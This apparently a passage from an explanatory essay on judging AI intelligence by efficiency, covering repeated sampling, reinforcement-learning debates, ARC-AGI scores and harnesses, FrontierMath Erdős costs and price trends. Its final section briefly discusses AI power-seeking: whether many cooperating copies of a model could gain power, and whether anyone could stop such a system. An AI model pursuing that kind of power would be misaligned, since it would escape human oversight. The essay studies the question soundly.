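The title alludes to the monkeys who would eventually type out Shakespeare, but the model does far better than random typing. A repair of 100 characters has about 10¹⁹⁸ alternatives of the same length, yet the model found working repairs within 250 tries because its training had already made sensible repairs much more likely than gibberish. In repeated sampling, as in blind search, a failed attempt has no influence on the next one, so each further gain takes many more attempts.

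The score on a whole set of problems can also stall and then rise again. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half the set, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving each problem in the other half. After 100 attempts, it has solved almost all of the easier half and almost none of the rest, so it scores about 50%. After 1,000 attempts it scores only 55%, but after 10,000 it scores 82%.

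Trying many answers also requires a way to recognize the right one. A program can check a software repair or a formal proof, but most questions have no automatic check. A common substitute is to take the most frequent answer, which works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, extra attempts make this method more likely to choose the wrong answer.

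Long reasoning uses computation differently, because each step can build on earlier ones. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each with a 50% chance of going right. A model that writes out all ten steps before checking the result needs about 1,000 attempts, or 10,000 steps. If it notices each mistake immediately and retries only that step, it needs about 20 steps, a saving like the one the thief got from the clicking lock. Real models often miss their mistakes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

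### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers teach models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. In 2025, researchers disputed whether this gives a model new abilities or only lets it use existing ones with less computation.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems they could solve.

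An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an untrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, and training changes this to 80% on one and zero on the other. Training then raises the average score on a single attempt from 5% to 40%. But with 200 attempts per problem, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

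One reply was that the untrained models may have guessed some of their correct answers. Some mathematics tests ask only for a whole number from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right number about 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct, and found that the trained models then stayed ahead. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

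Under an efficiency-based definition, it matters less whether a model could already solve a problem before training. If training raises the chance of success from 1% to 50%, the expected number of attempts falls from 100 to 2, which is a large gain in efficiency either way. It's also hard to say what a model can "already" solve without stating how many attempts it gets, because any model that gives every token some probability can eventually produce any proof, as can typing at random.

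At realistic budgets, there is a limit to how many problems more attempts can solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight across both runs combined. After 32 runs of GPT-5 on the wider FrontierMath collection, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* ruled out a large number of further problems that another 100 attempts would solve. Even when Epoch pooled these runs with those of many other models, it expected the share of problems solved to stay below 70%. Later models have passed that figure, so the limit was specific to the models of 2025.

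### Program search on the ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a pattern or to remove everything except the largest shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle.

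A 30-by-30 grid with ten colours can take 10⁹⁰⁰ forms, which is too many to try every possible answer, but a computer can try every short program. Suppose a programmer writes 100 basic operations, such as "rotate" or "fill the enclosed area". These make 100 million sequences of four, and a computer can test each sequence on the example pairs and keep those that fit. Each operation added to the sequence makes the search 100 times longer, so the method works only for rules that a few of the programmer's operations can express.

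Brute-force program search worked much better than it should on a test of intelligence. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through programs. Chollet and colleagues later reported that the competition's entries, which all used some form of brute-force program search, had together solved 49%. The puzzles were new to the programs, as Chollet's definition requires, but about half had rules simple enough to find without using failed programs to help choose the next one to try.

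The next large advance also used a great deal of computation. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle. ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that runs the tests, put the cost at about $20 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computation, o3 scored 87.5%, a gain of about 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of computation. OpenAI never sold that version of o3, so its price is unknown. Estimates for the larger run have ranged from about $3,000 to $30,000 per puzzle.

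But o3 did more than repeat the program searchers' approach on more hardware. Earlier language models had scored very poorly on these puzzles, and o3 outscored the 2020 entries with six attempts per puzzle. Making about a thousand more attempts reduced its failures from 24.3% to 12.5%. Most of its score therefore came from better proposals, although the most expensive part came from making more of them.

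In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. Using an estimate of $4,500 per puzzle for the larger o3 run, it calculated that the price had fallen about 390-fold in a year.

Chollet and colleagues had meanwhile released ARC-AGI-2, which left out puzzles that the program searches of 2020 had solved. Many of the new puzzles combine several rules or have a rule that changes with context, so the shortest program that solves them is longer. Each puzzle was solved by at least two ordinary people without training. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the best of 15,154 entries in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. General-purpose models have since scored much higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

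### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces the grids with simple games. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes turn-based environments that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize scores a system by how many actions it needs on each level compared with people. The formula published at launch divides the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit for a level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%, so pressing buttons at random until something works earns almost no credit.

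Like Chollet's formula, the score ignores how much a system computes between actions, so AIXI would do superbly. ARC Prize reports the cost separately.

Spending a lot on the test did not help the models of early 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and cost about $10,000 to run, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often noticed what an action did but failed to fit their observations together. They also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as the arcade game Breakout and wasted actions as a result. That mistake looks more like recalling the wrong game than a shortage of computation.

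In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. The conditions differed in the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and what it can remember. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for several levels of reasoning effort:

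| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In both columns, the runs with more reasoning cost less. Astra finished games in fewer actions when it reasoned more about each action, so it made fewer calls to the model. With the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort cut the cost by 46% and raised the score by 24 points. In blind search, by contrast, every improvement requires more computation.

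The Standard run cost about 2.6 times as much as GPT-5.5's and scored 146 times as high, so the extra money can't explain the result. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Nobody outside OpenAI can see how many possible rules the model considered before each action, but it rarely acted at random in the games.

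TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes Astra's near-perfect score to the harness software. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW says the fair comparison with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

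OpenAI had complained about that harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly because it couldn't remember its own reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model reached 38.3% with memory and condensing turned on. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are fair if developers report them along with the cost, but that a harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format is not.

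Chollet's distinction seems right. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a page of notes would also play worse, and few people would take the lower score as the true measure of that person's intelligence. A harness that contained the rules of the games would be more like Jones writing puns for Block's machine. The Provider Adapter supplies memory, not answers, so most of the credit for the 99.9% belongs to the model.

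It is less certain that Astra learned the games as efficiently as its action count suggests. Developers have known the format since March and could have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Under Chollet's formula, training on similar games adds to a system's priors and lowers its score, but the action count doesn't measure that training.

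Several companies have since reached Astra's level. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November, but doesn't give the harness or the cost. Other recent models do well on the older puzzles but fail at the games. A DeepSeek model from October scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Solving a puzzle is evidently much easier when the solver is given all the evidence than when it has to find the evidence itself.

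### Open problems on a fixed budget

A developer could have trained a model on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but not on the solution to an unsolved problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

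Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announcing AI solutions to famous problems often don't reveal how many problems they tried or what the attempts cost. When the failures aren't reported, the announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator", and nobody can calculate the efficiency of the method that produced them.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. It disproved one statement for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. Four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied software, and Astra solved three more problems:

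| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The cheapest solutions to the five problems cost $1,586 in total, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000. That is about $44,000 per problem solved, compared with $10,000 in the original run. Spending 11 times as much solved two and a half times as many problems, although some of the money went on solving the same ones again.

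Repeated sampling explains only part of the improvement. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so Astra may have needed longer attempts more than extra ones. It also failed in all 172 attempts at the other 63 problems. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of 172 failures would have been about 1 in 7,000, but a 1% chance would be consistent with that result. Astra therefore either could not solve most of the remaining problems or could solve them only at a much higher cost.

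The budget also covers translating the proof into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version is 1.2 million lines long, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model might find a proof within its $300 budget but run out of money before it finishes the translation.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's release that month of over 700 proofs. The list doesn't give the cost of the outside solutions, so they show what AI can achieve but not how efficiently. An earlier claim that a model had produced a major result for $2,000 also left out costs. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* responds that the total must include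 failed attempts and some of the cost of developing the model.

### The price of a given result

Many more systems have published prices than published counts of operations, so researchers often measure efficiency at the time of use by price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on several kinds of benchmark had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers, they attributed a factor of about 3 per year to better methods.

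An efficiency-based definition of intelligence has to separate better methods from cheaper hardware. Otherwise, cheaper chips would raise every model's score, as cheap memory did for Block's lookup table. If a model became 100 times cheaper over two years, better methods might account for only a factor of 9, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate.

Prices have not fallen at every step, because developers also release larger models and run them for longer on each task. TNW cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra scored the same on a general index as the model it replaced but cost 75% more per task. Two months later, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the first Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

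OpenAI had cut the price per token by only 20%. If the mix of tokens stayed the same, the new model must have used less than about 42% as many tokens as the old one. On another of OpenAI's tests, it produced 22% fewer output tokens, a much smaller saving. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product, but they suggest that even one model's gain in efficiency over another depends heavily on the task.

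These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the price of matching last year's best result can fall quickly while the price of this year's best result rises. AI therefore appears to be getting more expensive when we compare only the newest models at their highest settings, but cheaper when we hold the score fixed.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He wrote that researchers like to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a simpler method that can use more computation overtakes theirs. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could use unlimited computation. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

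Sutton's lesson concerns how performance changes as computation gets cheaper. He recommends methods whose output keeps rising with more resources, but doesn't claim that a method is better for wasting the computation it has. So even if he is right that the methods that win are the ones that use the most computation, it doesn't follow that an efficiency-based definition rewards the wrong thing. AlphaZero fits the lesson because it learned chess without human knowledge, yet it searches far less than Stockfish during play.

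The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people were still supplying ingenuity, but in a different place. For example, people had to design networks that recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture, because learning this separately for each position would take far more data. Efficiency has also improved alongside scale. Hernandez and Brown calculated in 2020 that training a network to match a famous image classifier from 2012 took 44 times less computation than it had seven years earlier. In the same year, Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models needed fewer examples than smaller ones to predict text equally well. A developer can therefore use more computation to train a model that needs less data, which raises its score under Chollet's formula even if it lowers the quotient.

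A recent result on the ARC puzzles seems at first to count against Sutton. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with only 75 million parameters, whose designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the model. Training it from scratch and generating all its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Assuming a cost of $3 an hour, that is about three cents for each of the 400 public puzzles. o3 had reached almost the same score on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for about $20 each.

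But the small model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, where the best general models now score above 95%. Combining eight copies raised its score to 22%. Knowledge of the grids helped a great deal on the easier puzzles and much less on the harder ones, which is roughly what Sutton would predict. The small model is far more efficient at grid puzzles, but it would be useless in a conversation.

### Efficiency and impact

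Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence so that a wasteful system could still count as dangerous or useful. The Erdős problems show why this is sensible. Astra disproved the same statement six times, at costs between $47 and $271, and each disproof established the same result. Even at $44,000 per solution, a wealthy company could pay for hundreds.

Efficiency affects how many people can afford a system and how soon. When the price of a result falls from thousands of dollars to $10, individuals can attempt projects that only a large laboratory could attempt before. But a system's impact also depends on its owner's budget, the value of the results and whether anyone else can stop it.

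In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) separates intelligence from power for a different reason. He recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Somebody objected that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concludes that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that physicists don't run the world, and that political power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate.

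Whether Stalin's authority counts as a resource or an achievement depends on when one starts counting, as it did for the work of filling Block's table. If we start when he already controlled a state, dividing by resources seems to solve the problem, because he had far more at his disposal than a physicist at a desk. But in 1900 he was a former seminary student with almost nothing, and measured from then, he turned very few resources into enormous power. Luck complicates the score further, since thousands of other revolutionaries began with as little and achieved little.

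Patel thinks that training AI on valuable tasks such as coding, which is the current way of making it more capable, is not strongly connected with gaining power. He accepts that a machine could have a politician's skills and drives. But he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world. He argues that groups benefit from intelligence more reliably than individuals do. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

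A commenter on the essay replied that this distinction between individuals and groups may not protect us, because one model can run as thousands of nearly identical copies that cooperate. This is a reasonable objection even if Patel is right about where power comes from, since the copies could supply the cooperation that a lone physicist lacks. They would still need access to money, machines or people, which mathematical skill doesn't provide. A thousand copies could do far more than one, but they would use a thousand times as much computation and probably duplicate some of each other's work, so their efficiency score would be lower.
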